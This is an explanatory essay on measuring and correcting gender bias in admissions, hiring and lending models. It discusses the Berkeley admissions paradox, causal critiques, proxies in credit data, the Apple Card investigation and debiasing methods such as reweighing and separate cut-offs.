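The standard example is graduate admission to the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973, which Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell analysed two years later. The university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* (Freedman, Pisani and Purves, 1998) gives the figures for the six largest departments, where the gap was wider.

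| Department | Share of men admitted | Share of women admitted | Men who applied | Women who applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| Total | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

Women had a higher admission rate than men in four of the six departments and a slightly lower one in the other two. The totals favour men because 51% of men applied to departments A and B, which were easy to get into, while only 7% of women did. Freedman and colleagues removed this effect by weighting each department's admission rates by its total number of applicants, men and women combined. This gives an overall rate of 39% for men and 43% for women. Nearly all of the women's lead comes from department A, where only 108 women applied. Without that department,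 both rates are about 33%.

The simplest diagram has two paths. One arrow runs directly from gender to admission, and another path runs from gender to the choice of department and from there to admission. As equations:

department = f(gender)

admission = g(gender, department)

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who did most to develop these diagrams, equates discrimination with the direct arrow from gender to admission. An analyst measures that direct effect by holding the department fixed and estimating how the chance of admission would change if the applicants' gender changed. By that standard, the table shows little sign of discrimination against women.

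But whether to hold the department fixed depends on how analysts judge the other path, and several histories could have produced the same table. Women may have preferred the subjects in departments C to F. Departments A and B may have had a reputation for treating women badly, which kept most women from applying. Or the university may have given less money, and therefore fewer places, to the subjects that women chose. Controlling for department makes sense in the first case, but in the other two it would hide the discrimination.

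Bickel and colleagues concluded that the admissions committees had been fair on the whole, and that upbringing and schooling had steered women towards crowded and poorly funded fields. Even if that is correct, people still have to decide whether a university may pass on a disadvantage that began at school, which they can't do from admission figures.

More data would settle some other doubts. The table doesn't include applicants' qualifications, and the 108 women who applied to department A may have been so well qualified that even an 82% admission rate was too low. An unrecorded factor could also distort the comparison within departments. For example, if applicants' home states affected both their choice of department and their chances of admission, men and women in the same department might differ in ways unrelated to how the committee treated them.

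### Can gender change while all else stays the same?

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, object to the diagram itself. The two equations rely on modularity, the assumption that an analyst can change one arrow without changing the others. If this holds, the analyst can set an applicant's sex to "male", keep the department the same, and measure the effect of sex alone.

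Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that discrimination is not about sex in this isolated sense. They compare sex with religion. Nobody could measure the effect of being Catholic apart from Sunday Mass, the Pope and belief in the resurrection, because Catholicism consists of such things rather than merely causing them. Similarly, being a woman in our society partly means being expected to study literature rather than mathematics, which they call "a male-y thing".

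They give the example of a university that refuses applicants with attached earlobes. This would be irrational, but it wouldn't be wrong in the special way that sex discrimination is. It would become that kind of wrong if society also steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics and towards the humanities. So the direct effect is objectionable because of the patterns that the diagram sets aside as indirect effects. They therefore doubt that it helps to ask how a university would treat women if equal numbers of men and women applied to study mathematics, since its actual applicants live in a world where the numbers are unequal.

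The objection also applies to the test of changing "Ms" to "Mr". A recruiter may read a three-year gap as childcare on a woman's CV and as unemployment on a man's. Changing the title also changes what the gap suggests, so the analyst measures the combined effect of the new title and the new reading of the gap.

Several philosophers have replied, mostly using race as their example. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, argues that such experiments change a signal, such as the name on a CV, and not race itself. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, reject this solution and defend the idea that race itself can be a cause. They imagine a bird trained to peck at anything red. It pecks at a crimson object both because the object is crimson and because it is red, although being red is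 not a separate property added to being crimson. Race or gender can likewise be a cause at a general level, even though it consists of more specific things such as names, schooling and other people's expectations. Changing someone's gender in the model means changing some of these. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) offers a more technical way to ask "what if" without assuming modularity.

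These replies show that the tests can work, but analysts still have to use judgement. Mossé and colleagues say that analysts must state which features make up the category, and that different answers lead to different verdicts about discrimination. The other side accepts that tests are possible. *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters* says only that any test needs a theory of what race is and a theory of what fair treatment would be. Changing "Mr" to "Ms" on an application is therefore still useful for showing whether a model treats the two titles differently, but it doesn't measure how much being a woman disadvantages an applicant overall.

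### Career gaps, part-time hours and strength tests

Employers face the same judgement whenever a feature is relevant to the job and also correlates with gender. A three-year career gap may mean that a nurse's licence has lapsed, or that a programmer has never used the current tools. It may also mean that someone looked after a child and has forgotten very little. An analyst can check how past recruits with gaps performed, and whether the gap still predicts anything once the model includes a skills test. If it doesn't, the employer loses nothing by ignoring it. If people returning from a gap need three extra months to become fully productive, the employer has to decide whether that justifies turning away more women than men. In a country that conscripts only men, penalising career gaps could disadvantage men.

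A model can treat part-time work as a sign of less experience or of less commitment. Someone who worked half-time for ten years has had roughly five years of full-time practice, and a model that counts hours of practice treats men and women with the same hours alike. A model that deducts further points for having worked part-time treats it as a lack of commitment, which is much harder to defend. If the job requires full-time work, the employer can ask all applicants whether they can do it instead of guessing from their past. Whether the job has to be full-time is a separate question, and the employer can't answer it from its records if everyone who has held the job worked full-time.

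With physical strength, the link to the work can be much more direct. Suppose firefighters must be able to drag an unconscious adult out of a building, and more men than women pass a test of this. A pass mark set at the level the work demands is easy to justify, even if it leaves a large gap. Using strength to rank those who pass would widen the gap further, perhaps by rewarding strength that nobody uses on the job. An analyst can estimate the level above which more strength no longer improves performance. But better equipment or a second firefighter could lower that level, and people have to weigh the cost and danger of relying on them.

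In all three cases, the analyst can narrow the disagreement by replacing a vague proxy with a direct measure of what the job needs. People must still decide how much the employer has to benefit to justify a given disadvantage to one gender.

### Why a biased label escapes these checks

Analysts usually check whether a feature is relevant to the job by comparing it with recorded performance, but this fails if the record is biased. Fabris and colleagues warn that stereotypes about competence may lower supervisors' ratings of women. Women's ratings can also suffer when few managers are women and managers favour people they get on with.

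Suppose the managers at a sales firm rate every woman half a point too low on a five-point scale. Women there spend more time training new colleagues, and the firm records those hours accurately. A model trained to predict the ratings may put a negative weight on training others because the people who do it have lower ratings. The inputs look fine, since the hours are correct and training colleagues is useful. Changing "Ms" to "Mr" has no effect because the model never receives the title. Measuring how much each input contributes to the prediction reveals that training others lowers it, but this seems justified because it matches the ratings. Error rates calculated from the same ratings will not reveal the problem either.

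The analyst has to test the label, here the managers' ratings, separately. One way is to compare the ratings with something managers do not judge, such as sales. If women rated three sell as much as men rated four, the ratings probably understate the women's work. Another way is to have outsiders rate samples of work without names. Neither test is perfect. Sales figures, for example, may favor men because managers gave them the best territories. Somebody has to decide which record to trust, and the model's predictions will depend on that choice.

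### Estimating gaps when nobody recorded gender

Most of these tests require the analyst to know each person's gender, but many organisations never ask for it. *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (Andrus and Villeneuve, 2022) describes three ways to get this information. People can state their own gender, which probably gives the most accurate records but leaves many blanks. Paid staff can label people from photographs or documents, which is expensive and less accurate. Or a program can infer gender from other data, as in the Jobindex study, which used first names. This method is cheap and common but most prone to error, and people may never learn that it was used on them.

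Inference errors usually make a gap look smaller than it is, because each group then contains some people from the other. If a is the share of people labelled as men who are really women, and b is the share of people labelled as women who are really men, then:

measured gap = true gap × (1 − a − b)

If the true gap is ten percentage points and one person in ten is mislabelled in each group, the analyst will measure a gap of eight points. The analyst can ask a sample of people for their gender, use the answers to estimate a and b, the shares mislabelled in each group, and then correct the figure, here by dividing eight by 0.8. Some analysts use probabilities instead of labelling each person as a woman or a man, so someone whose name belongs to a woman 80% of the time counts as 0.8 of a woman and 0.2 of a man. This method also understates the gap if men and women with the same name get different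 decisions.

The correction assumes that an employer selects mislabelled people at the same rate as others of their gender, which may be false. A woman called Alex may do better than other women because recruiters take her for a man. Andrus and Villeneuve note that labels given by other people can be useful when discrimination depends on how someone is perceived. An analyst should group applicants by the gender their names suggest when testing whether recruiters react to female names, but has to ask people their gender to find out whether women as a whole get fewer jobs.

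## Does removing gender from the data produce equal treatment?

Many organisations don't record gender because they, or the lawmakers who regulate them, hope that a model without this information will treat men and women equally. Leaving gender out ensures that a woman and a man with otherwise identical files get the same score. It doesn't ensure equal selection rates, equal error rates or equally accurate predictions, and in several studies of lending it made women worse off.

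Removing gender from the data is appealing because it takes almost no work, customers can follow the reasoning, and some laws require it of lenders. It also prevents a model from subtracting points because an applicant is a woman. Goldman Sachs, the bank behind the Apple Card, responded to the 2019 complaints by stating that "we do not know your gender or marital status".

Removing gender from the data can fail to produce equal treatment because the model can still infer gender from proxies. It can also fail when the model cannot distinguish women from men, because it then applies one pattern to both, learned mostly from whichever group has more records.

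### Proxies in credit records

In *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026) looked for proxies for gender in the public records of 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan. They trained models to predict default without gender, then trained others to predict gender from the remaining data. The best gender model scored 0.65, where random guessing would score 0.5. Age and marital status were the most useful predictors. When the models received only financial data, credit limit and latest bill also carried some information about gender.

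The default models nevertheless had nearly equal selection and error rates for men and women. The evidence is too weak to support Navya and colleagues' conclusion that ordinary audits miss a hidden bias. A score of 0.65 is modest, well below what Parasurama and Sedoc got from CVs, and it doesn't show that the default models used gender against women.

Proxies can work in women's favour. Andreeva and Matuszyk (2019), in *The law of equal opportunities or unintended consequences?*, built scoring models from about 79,000 car loans made by a European bank. Of the women, 1.3% had missed two monthly payments in a row, compared with 1.8% of the men, so a model that included gender gave women lower risk estimates. When they removed gender, the model gave about a fifth more weight to working in a mostly female occupation, which also lowered the risk estimate. This restored some of the advantage women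 had lost, but only for women in those jobs.

### How a model applies the men's pattern to women

Anton Ovchinnikov, a professor of management analytics, gives an example of the second problem in INSEAD Knowledge's *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias*. In the lending data he studied, women were better borrowers than otherwise similar men, so a woman with three years' work experience could be as creditworthy as a man with five. But about 80% of past borrowers worldwide are men, so a model that isn't given applicants' gender mostly reflects how men with the same experience have repaid.

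This example uses invented repayment rates. Four in five borrowers at each level of experience are men, and the lender approves anyone with at least a 90% chance of repaying.

| Work experience | Men who repay | Women who repay | All borrowers who repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | 88% | 93% | 89% |
| Five years | 93% | 97% | 94% |

A model that is given applicants' gender approves the women with three years' experience and rejects the men. A gender-blind model can use only the last column, so it rejects everyone with three years' experience. The women lose loans they would have repaid, and the lender loses the interest.

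The size of the mistake depends on how many women are in the records:

underestimate for women = (men's share of borrowers) × (women's repayment rate − men's repayment rate)

At three years of experience, the model underestimates women's repayment rate by 0.8 × 5, or four percentage points. It overestimates men's by the women's share times the same difference, or one point. The error per person is therefore larger for the smaller group. If women repaid less often than men with the same experience, the blind model would overestimate women and underestimate men.

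### The simulation by Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues

Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, after hearing from bankers and insurers who said they were obeying the law but still seeing unequal results for women. They used a public dataset of more than 300,000 borrowers from Home Credit, an international lender that had collected the data in a country that allows gender in credit models. They built traditional statistical models and machine-learning models, then simulated each model's decisions under three kinds of legal rule.

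| Rule simulated | May the lender record gender? | May the model use it to decide? | What the lender can do about a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Yes | Yes | Include gender in the model |
| European Union | Yes | No | Measure the gap and use gender while preparing the data or choosing settings |
| United States (loans other than mortgages) | No | No | Very little, unless it guesses gender |

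Removing gender from the model made the gap between men's and women's precision (the share of approved applicants who repay) nearly 2.8 times as large. It also cut the lender's profit by about 0.25%, because the lender issued fewer loans. The 2.8 ratio doesn't show how large the gap was, but a figure in Smith School of Business' *AI Bias* suggests that the effect on applicants was substantial. In one simulation, allowing the model to use gender reduced women's rejection rates by 30 to 50% and left men's unchanged.

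The machine-learning models discriminated less than the traditional ones and were more profitable, but they too got worse without gender. In a traditional model, leaving gender out distorts the weights on the features that correlate with it. In machine learning, it also changes which features engineers construct and which the training procedure keeps. For example, an engineer with data on gender can combine it with work experience, so that a year of experience counts differently for women. *Why Talking about ethics is not enough* (de Oliveira and Ruiz, 2021) reports that an earlier draft of the study found that features built with gender mattered 19 times as much, on average, for predictions about women as for those about men.

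Kelley and colleagues then tested four remedies. Two rebalance the training data by removing some men's records or duplicating women's. In the invented example, equal numbers of men and women would raise the pooled repayment rate for applicants with three years' experience from 89% to 90.5%, just above the cut-off. The lender would then approve the women it had wrongly rejected, but also men whose chance of repaying is only 88%. Rebalancing therefore reduces discrimination but can cost the lender money.

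In the third remedy, engineers use gender to choose the model's general settings, such as how many variables it contains, but leave gender out when they calculate the weights. This also reduced discrimination, again with a small loss of profit.

The fourth remedy works even where a lender is not allowed to ask for gender. A company that operates in several countries trains a second model to guess gender, using data from countries where the law allows it to collect this information, and uses the model's guesses in the others. The guesses were up to 91% accurate, and using them reduced discrimination by almost 70% and raised profit by 0.15%. In the draft, guessing gender was also the most effective remedy, reducing discrimination by 62%, compared with 25% for choosing settings, 9% for removing men and 3% for adding women.

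It is also the hardest to reconcile with blinding, since the lender still uses gender. De Oliveira and Ruiz note that American law prohibits it. And if the model mistakes a creditworthy woman for a man, she may still be denied a loan.

### Loans that lenders actually made

*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) examines what a lender charged in practice rather than in a simulation. It uses the records of 79,251 three-year loans that an American online platform made in 2019, including all the features the platform's model used. Software approved and priced every loan without human intervention and without using gender. For the audit, the platform estimated each borrower's gender from their first name.

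Comparing default rates can mislead, because a lender that approves everyone below a 10% risk will see different default rates among men and women if one group has more people just under the limit. The same caution applies to the precision figures in the Home Credit simulation. Coots and colleagues compared profits instead. If a lender prices each loan to match its risk, loans to men and women should earn about the same return. The platform earned 8.3% a year on loans to men and 9.1% on loans to women, which suggests that women paid too much for the risk they posed.

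The platform lost a larger share of the money it lent to men than to women, and its own profit targets were higher for men. Its aim of earning higher returns on riskier loans is therefore unlikely to explain the gap. The most likely cause was the risk estimate. The platform wouldn't share its scores, so Coots and colleagues trained a gender-blind model on the same features, and it overestimated the risk of lending to women. Adding gender and race corrected the errors, but a lender that did this would break American law.

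They found the opposite for race. The blind model underestimated the risk of Black borrowers, which made their loans relatively cheap. The correction that lowered women's prices would raise prices for Black borrowers, so someone who favours it for women has to decide whether to accept it for race as well.

*Gender as a Risk Factor* (2025) found a similar pattern for gender in 9,707 loans from a Lithuanian lending website, where men and women with similar profiles paid almost the same interest. Among borrowers with the same credit rating, age, education and loan amount, a man's odds of default were 37% higher than a woman's. The women were in effect subsidising the men, although women earned less on average. The analysis did not include household composition, so partners' incomes or children may explain some of the difference.

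Removing gender from the European car loan data changed who would get credit. Andreeva and Matuszyk looked at unmarried applicants, because in married couples the husband often applies for both. If the bank rejected the riskiest 60%, a model with gender would turn down 71% of the men and 45% of the women. Without gender, it would turn down 65% of the men and 54% of the women. The two models were equally accurate overall, so a bank that checked only accuracy would have no reason to prefer either.

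### What the Apple Card investigation found

David Heinemeier Hansson, a software developer, complained that his Apple Card limit was 20 times his wife's. He blamed sex discrimination and objected that customer service could not explain the algorithm behind the decision. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, replied that the same thing had happened to him and his wife. PaymentsJournal's *Holy Algorithm Apple Card Shines with NY Banking Examiner* quotes him as saying that he got "10x the credit limit" although the couple had no separate accounts or assets. Within days, Goldman Sachs raised both women's limits to match their husbands'.

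These were allegations about a few couples. The New York State Department of Financial Services interviewed people who had complained, read several thousand pages of records and ran a statistical analysis of the applications. It found no policy of giving women lower limits. For everyone who had complained to the department, the bank could give lawful reasons for its decision, such as debt, income or missed payments. The card also did not allow a second user on an account, so a spouse who would normally have shared one had to apply alone, with only their own credit history.

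The department did criticise the bank's customer service and lack of transparency. The bank had made customers wait six months to appeal against a credit limit, and American law required it to explain refusals but not low limits. Hansson was right that nobody had given him an explanation, though the investigation did not support his charge of discrimination.

INSEAD Knowledge attributes the bank's clearance to the absence of gender from its algorithms, but the department also relied on its finding that men and women with equivalent credit characteristics got similar results. A gender-blind model that uses only those characteristics will always pass that test. Coots and colleagues point out that an audit that adjusts for every feature such a model uses will find no effect of gender, even if the model systematically misjudges women's risk. To detect that problem, the department would have had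 to compare how men and women with the same scores repaid, and it reported no such comparison. Its findings are therefore strong evidence against deliberate discrimination, but they do not show that the limits matched women's actual risk.

### Deleting the proxies as well

If other features act as proxies for gender, a designer might delete them too. Andreeva and Matuszyk used a statistical map of their data to find the features directly linked to gender, which were marital status, income and occupation. They measured accuracy as the chance that the model would rank a random defaulter as riskier than a random customer who repaid. Accuracy was 89.0% with only gender removed and 88.1% with the three linked features removed as well. The loss was small, but more than chance would explain.

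They then removed the number of children, which was linked to gender only through marital status and occupation. Accuracy fell to 87.9%, and this last drop was small enough to be chance. They call the decision to remove this feature subjective, and someone else might have kept it or gone on to remove the next one. In the Taiwanese data, deleting every personal characteristic still left clues to gender in the credit limit and the bills.

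Designers cannot rely on a statistical test to decide when to stop removing features correlated with gender. With enough records, even a tiny correlation becomes detectable, so deleting every correlated feature could remove most of the data. Andreeva and Matuszyk note that the law does not make clear how strong a link is acceptable.

Deleting features that correlate with gender also discards information unrelated to gender. A lender that ignores income, for example, may approve people who cannot afford the payments. Deletion doesn't solve the problem of the pooled model either. If women are the safer borrowers, removing occupation takes away one of the few features that still distinguished some of them from men. The designer would do better to ask what each feature contributes to a fair judgement of the applicant, as with career gaps and strength tests, and not only whether it correlates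 with gender.

### When leaving gender out costs little accuracy

The case for blinding is stronger than these lending studies suggest. *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* (Höltgen and Oliver, 2025) starts from the observation that many models can predict equally well while selecting different people, which researchers call model multiplicity. Accuracy alone therefore does not justify choosing a model that uses gender, because a fairer one may be just as accurate.

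The reason lies with people near the cut-off. Suppose a model selects anyone with at least a 50% chance of success. If p is a person's true chance, reversing the decision for a group of such people costs:

loss of accuracy = 2 × |p − 0.5| × (the group's share of all applicants)

If 5% of applicants have a 52% chance of success, rejecting them all lowers accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. But if those applicants are mostly men or mostly women, rejecting them can greatly change the selection rates for men and women.

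A common kind of model, logistic regression, can create a large gap at exactly this point. It adds up the weighted features to get a total z, then converts the total into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If gender is one of the features, the model adds the same amount to z for every man. The curve is steepest around 50%, so an addition that raises one man's estimate from 90% to 95% raises another's from 50% to 68%. A model fitted to reproduce an average difference between men and women can therefore produce a much bigger difference in borderline cases.

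Höltgen and Oliver used New York census data to predict from education who earned at least $50,000. When the model also had data on sex, it required men to have at least a two-year college degree and women to have at least a master's degree. It selected 48% of the men and 21% of the women. Without data on sex, the model set the same requirement for everyone and selected 39% of the men and 45% of the women, who had more of the higher degrees. Accuracy fell only from 70.0% to 69.9%.

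They repeated the comparison with more features, using American census data on income and employment and Swiss records of unemployed people. They tested race and citizenship as well as gender. Leaving out the protected attribute never reduced accuracy by more than 1% and typically narrowed the gap in selection rates by 15 to 80%.

Their practical example is a model designed for Austria's job centres, which would have offered expensive training only to people with a medium risk of long-term unemployment. The model deducted points for being a woman and further points for caring duties, which it counted only for women. As a result, it placed 5% of women and 3% of men in the high-risk group, which would have got no training. Its defenders said it reflected people's real chances in the labour market. After legal and political disputes, Austria had not put it into use.

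Höltgen and Oliver could not get the Austrian data, so they built similar models from the Swiss records. Their more accurate type of model placed 8.3% of women and 3.9% of men in the high-risk group when it used gender, and 6.1% and 4.5% when it did not. Removing gender barely changed how well the model ranked people by risk, and it would have given more women a chance of training, though nobody tested whether the training would have helped them find work.

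### When blinding helps and when it harms

These results are more consistent than they seem. In the New York and Swiss data, women had worse recorded outcomes than men, so a model that used gender penalized them, and removing gender ended the penalty. In the Home Credit, car loan and Lithuanian data, women had better outcomes than comparable men, so removing gender took away an advantage.

Whether blinding helps also depends on the measure. Höltgen and Oliver count a smaller gap in selection rates as an improvement. By that standard, blinding improved the car loan decisions too, because it narrowed the gap in rejection rates between unmarried men and women from 26 percentage points to 11. But it did so by rejecting more women, who were the better borrowers. Kelley and colleagues compared how often approved men and women repay, and by that measure blinding made things worse.

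Women are sometimes the riskier borrowers. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) describes a well-known set of 1,000 German loans in which 35% of the women and 28% of the men defaulted. The women were also younger and less likely to own their homes. If women still defaulted more often than men with similar files, a model blind to gender would tend to underestimate their risk. More women would get loans, but some would be unable to repay them.

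Removing gender from the data is therefore most useful when a model would otherwise penalise women for outcomes that reflect unequal treatment, such as employers' reluctance to hire them or managers' low ratings. It helps less if strong proxies for gender let the model reproduce the penalty. It does the most harm when the recorded outcomes are reliable, women do better than men with the same file, and women are a small minority in the data. Kelley describes this situation in Ivey Business School's *An Interview with Stephanie Kelley*. If men and women with the same file have the same outcomes, gender adds nothing to the prediction and the designer can safely leave it out.

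A designer can find out which of these situations applies by training the model with and without gender, as Höltgen and Oliver recommend, and looking at the people about whom the two versions make different decisions. A lender can check how these people repaid, but only if they received a loan. The lender must know its customers' gender to make this comparison, even if the final model never uses it. Kelley and colleagues argue that firms should at least be allowed to collect this information to measure discrimination, and should be held more accountable in return.

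## What can automated debiasing correct, and what does it leave to people?

If leaving gender out doesn't produce equal treatment, a designer can use debiasing software, which changes the data, the training or the outputs. This often brings a chosen measure closer to equality, at least on data similar to what the designer used to set up the software, but the correction may fail when the applicants change. The better-off group also usually loses some of what the other gains. People must still choose the measure, the groups and the label, and decide how much accuracy to give up.

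### Reweighing the data

Reweighing, a method by Kamiran and Calders, leaves every record as it is but makes some count more than others during training. *Through the Data Management Lens* (2021) describes its aim as demographic parity. Each record gets this weight:

weight = P(a) × P(y) / P(a, y)

Here a is the person's gender, y is the label, and P(a, y) is the share of records that have both. The numerator is the expected share if gender and label were unrelated.

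Suppose a firm's records cover 60 men and 40 women, and the firm hired 36 of the men and 12 of the women. It hired 48% of all applicants. If hiring had been unrelated to gender, hired women would make up 0.40 × 0.48, or 19.2%, of the records. They make up only 12%, so each gets a weight of 19.2 / 12, or 1.6.

| Records | Number | Expected share | Actual share | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men hired | 36 | 28.8% | 36% | 0.80 |
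| Men not hired | 24 | 31.2% | 24% | 1.30 |
| Women hired | 12 | 19.2% | 12% | 1.60 |
| Women not hired | 28 | 20.8% | 28% | 0.74 |

The 12 hired women now count as 19.2 people and the 28 rejected women as 20.8, so the women's weighted hiring rate is 48%. The men's rate is 28.8 out of 60, also 48%. Training then proceeds as usual, except that a mistake about a hired woman counts twice as much as the same mistake about a hired man. Some models cannot use weights, as *BiMi Sheets* (2025) points out. For those, the designer can draw a new training set in which records with high weights appear more often.

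Equal hiring rates in the weighted data do not guarantee that the model will select men and women at equal rates. If the firm tended to reject people with career gaps, whatever their gender, the model may still penalise gaps, which are more common among women.

### Changing the training

A designer can add a penalty for inequality to the error that training minimises:

total = error + λ × gap

The gap is the difference between men and women on the chosen measure, and λ is a number the designer sets. Suppose one model is wrong in 20% of cases and has a 12-point gap in selection rates, while another is wrong in 22% and has a 3-point gap. Training selects the model with the lower total of error rate plus λ times the gap. With λ at 0.1, the totals are 21.2 and 22.3, so it selects the more accurate model. With λ at 0.5, they are 26 and 23.5, so it selects the more equal one. Setting λ at 0.5 means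 accepting up to half a point more error for each point by which the gap narrows, and no calculation can show whether that trade-off is right.

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) describes another approach, adversarial training, in which the designer trains a second model, the adversary, to guess gender from the first model's output. In each round, the hiring model scores a batch of applicants and the adversary guesses their gender from the scores. The program then adjusts the adversary to guess better, and the hiring model to predict the label better while making the adversary guess worse.

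If no adversary could beat chance at guessing gender from the scores, men and women would have the same distribution of scores, and any cut-off would select both at the same rate. But when one adversary fails, another might still succeed. In the recommendation letters for anaesthetists, a small language model detected traces of gender that a larger one missed.

According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), changing how a model is trained typically gives the best trade-off between accuracy and equality. But this requires access to the training process, and Narla notes that organisations that buy a model from a vendor often don't have it.

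### Separate cut-offs

Hardt, Price and Srebro's method works on a finished model's scores, so the buyer of a model can use it too. An analyst takes past applicants whose outcomes are known and calculates men's and women's error rates separately at every cut-off. In an invented example, a cut-off of 60 selects 80% of the men who would succeed but only 65% of the women who would. Lowering the women's cut-off to 52 raises their figure to 80%, which gives equal opportunity.

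Equalised odds is harder to reach. Suppose these cut-offs also select 30% of the men who would fail and 35% of the women who would fail, because the scores are less accurate for women. Raising the women's cut-off would exclude capable women, but the analyst can instead equalise the odds by making the decisions about men less accurate. The program picks one man in ten at random, ignores his score and gives him an 80% chance of selection. It still selects 80% of the capable men, but now also selects 35% of the men who would fail. This equalises the odds without benefiting any woman, and some capable men lose their places by chance.

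Standard software makes random choices of this kind. Narla used a popular tool, Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer, and got different results from identical runs until he made it use the same sequence of random numbers each time. A borderline applicant could therefore pass on one run and fail on the next.

Separate cut-offs also require the employer to know each new applicant's gender, and the law may forbid using it this way. Reweighing uses gender only in training.

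### What people have to specify

Someone has to choose a fairness measure before any of these methods can run. Reweighing is designed for demographic parity, while penalties and separate cut-offs can be used for several measures, which conflict when base rates differ between men and women.

People also have to define the groups. Andrus and Villeneuve note that almost all proposed methods need data that record who belongs to which group. They warn that collecting such data can leave people with less say over what counts as unfair treatment of their own group. If the data record only two genders, a program will equalise results for those two and leave out everyone else.

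The label matters just as much, because the software cannot detect which labels are wrong. In *The Illusion of Fairness*, Sariola, Button and colleagues tested this for age, using an experiment in which researchers had sent some 40,000 invented CVs to American employers. The CVs were comparable apart from the applicant's age, but 19% of the younger applicants got a callback, compared with 14% of the older ones. Sariola and colleagues trained models on these decisions after equalising the callback rates in the training data, a common form of debiasing. The models could look fair by the usual tests, but when the team corrected the labels of applicants whose age had probably decided the outcome, a disparity of about 10% appeared.

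Equalising the totals had not identified which older applicants employers had wrongly turned down. Training on corrected labels reduced the disparity by up to 60% compared with equalising the rates. Sariola and colleagues could make this correction because they knew from the experiment's design that the two groups deserved equal callback rates, which an ordinary employer doesn't know about its applicants.

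Finally, somebody must decide how much accuracy to give up. Narla tried separate cut-offs on three models that predicted law students' results, with race as the protected attribute. The cut-offs removed about 96% of the gap in selection rates in all three, but accuracy fell by 16 percentage points in one model, 15 in another and only one in the third. Part of that loss came from using a different rule to set the cut-offs, not from requiring equality. Even so, a designer who tries several models may find one that narrows the gap with much less loss of accuracy than the first.

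### How the methods compare

No method is reliably the best. *Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) compared seven debiasing methods, including adversarial training and separate cut-offs, in 136 scenarios, each combining one of 44 datasets with a choice of protected attribute. Many of the changes in equality or accuracy were no bigger than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ranking of the methods varied between scenarios, and one of the better ones sometimes failed to run. On average, the best predictor of a method's effect was how easily the protected attribute could be guessed from the other features. A designer therefore has to test several methods on the organisation's own data.

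Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, applied eight debiasing methods to 32 prediction tasks, such as identifying good borrowers, to see who gains and who loses. The protected attribute was sex in 12 tasks and race or age in the rest. The table gives averages over all 32 tasks, first for the group that originally did better and then for the other group.

| Method | Share receiving the favourable prediction | Share of deserving people who received it |
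|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9%, 34.8% | 70.4%, 60.5% |
| Reweighing | 44.6%, 38.5% | 64.6%, 66.1% |
| Adversarial training | 46.2%, 35.4% | 65.4%, 64.9% |
| Adjusting outputs for equalised odds | 46.5%, 39.2% | 66.0%, 63.1% |

Reweighing cut the difference in average selection rates from 14 points to 6, while adversarial training cut it only to 11, mostly by lowering the higher rate. With both methods, fewer people in the better-off group received a favourable prediction, including fewer of those who deserved one.

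When a firm has a fixed number of jobs, each extra woman hired takes a place from somebody else, but a bank can make more loans. Chen and colleagues applied the most advanced of the eight methods only to the worse-off group. That group still gained, the other group kept its results, and the overall selection rate was just one percentage point higher than when they applied the method to everyone. The extra approvals may still cost the bank money, and it would have to decide whether to bear that cost.

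There is less evidence on sex alone. Using the mathematics results of 395 Portuguese students, Narla's three models selected the two sexes at rates 21 to 24 points apart. Narla then set a separate cut-off for each sex to equalise the rates. One model's gap fell to 1 point, another's barely changed, and the third's grew from 24 points to 36. The third model had almost memorised its training data, so cut-offs chosen on that data did not suit new students. Choosing them on data the model had not seen reduced its gap to less than 1 point. The same method gave very different results depending on which data was used to set the cut-offs, and few managers would think to ask about that.

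### Levelling down

In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell criticised methods that reach equality by making some people worse off without helping anyone. Philosophers call this levelling down. Suppose a screening model detects a disease in 90% of the men who have it and 80% of the women. Lowering the men's figure to 80% satisfies equal opportunity, but ten more of every hundred men with the disease go undiagnosed and no woman benefits. Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend setting a minimum standard for every group and improving the model for any group that falls below it.

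How often debiasing helps the worse-off group depends on the task. Chen and colleagues cite earlier studies of image and language models in which debiasing lowered performance for every group, or harmed the best-off group without helping the worst-off. In their own tests on tables of personal data, debiasing usually helped the worse-off group.

In Narla's study, a model of American loans predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest quarter. Using a separate cut-off for each income group brought that ratio to 0.97, almost perfect equality. But the model now predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every group, up from less than 4%, when only 20% had defaulted. The new rule for setting cut-offs probably explains part of the increase. An auditor who saw only the ratio would have approved a model that treated poor borrowers more harshly than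 before.

### Women and men are not the only groups

Equality between men and women can hide differences among women, and checking a second characteristic separately may not reveal them. Suppose 200 people apply, 50 in each of these groups:

| | Selected among under-40s | Selected among over-40s | Selected overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Women | 80% | 20% | 50% |

A model can select men and women at equal rates, and people over and under 40 at equal rates, but still select women over 40 at only a quarter of the rate for men over 40. In 2018 Michael Kearns and colleagues named this problem "fairness gerrymandering". They proposed a training method in which one program searches for the subgroup treated worst, taking its size into account, and another adjusts the model to reduce that gap. The two programs take turns until the search finds no serious gap.

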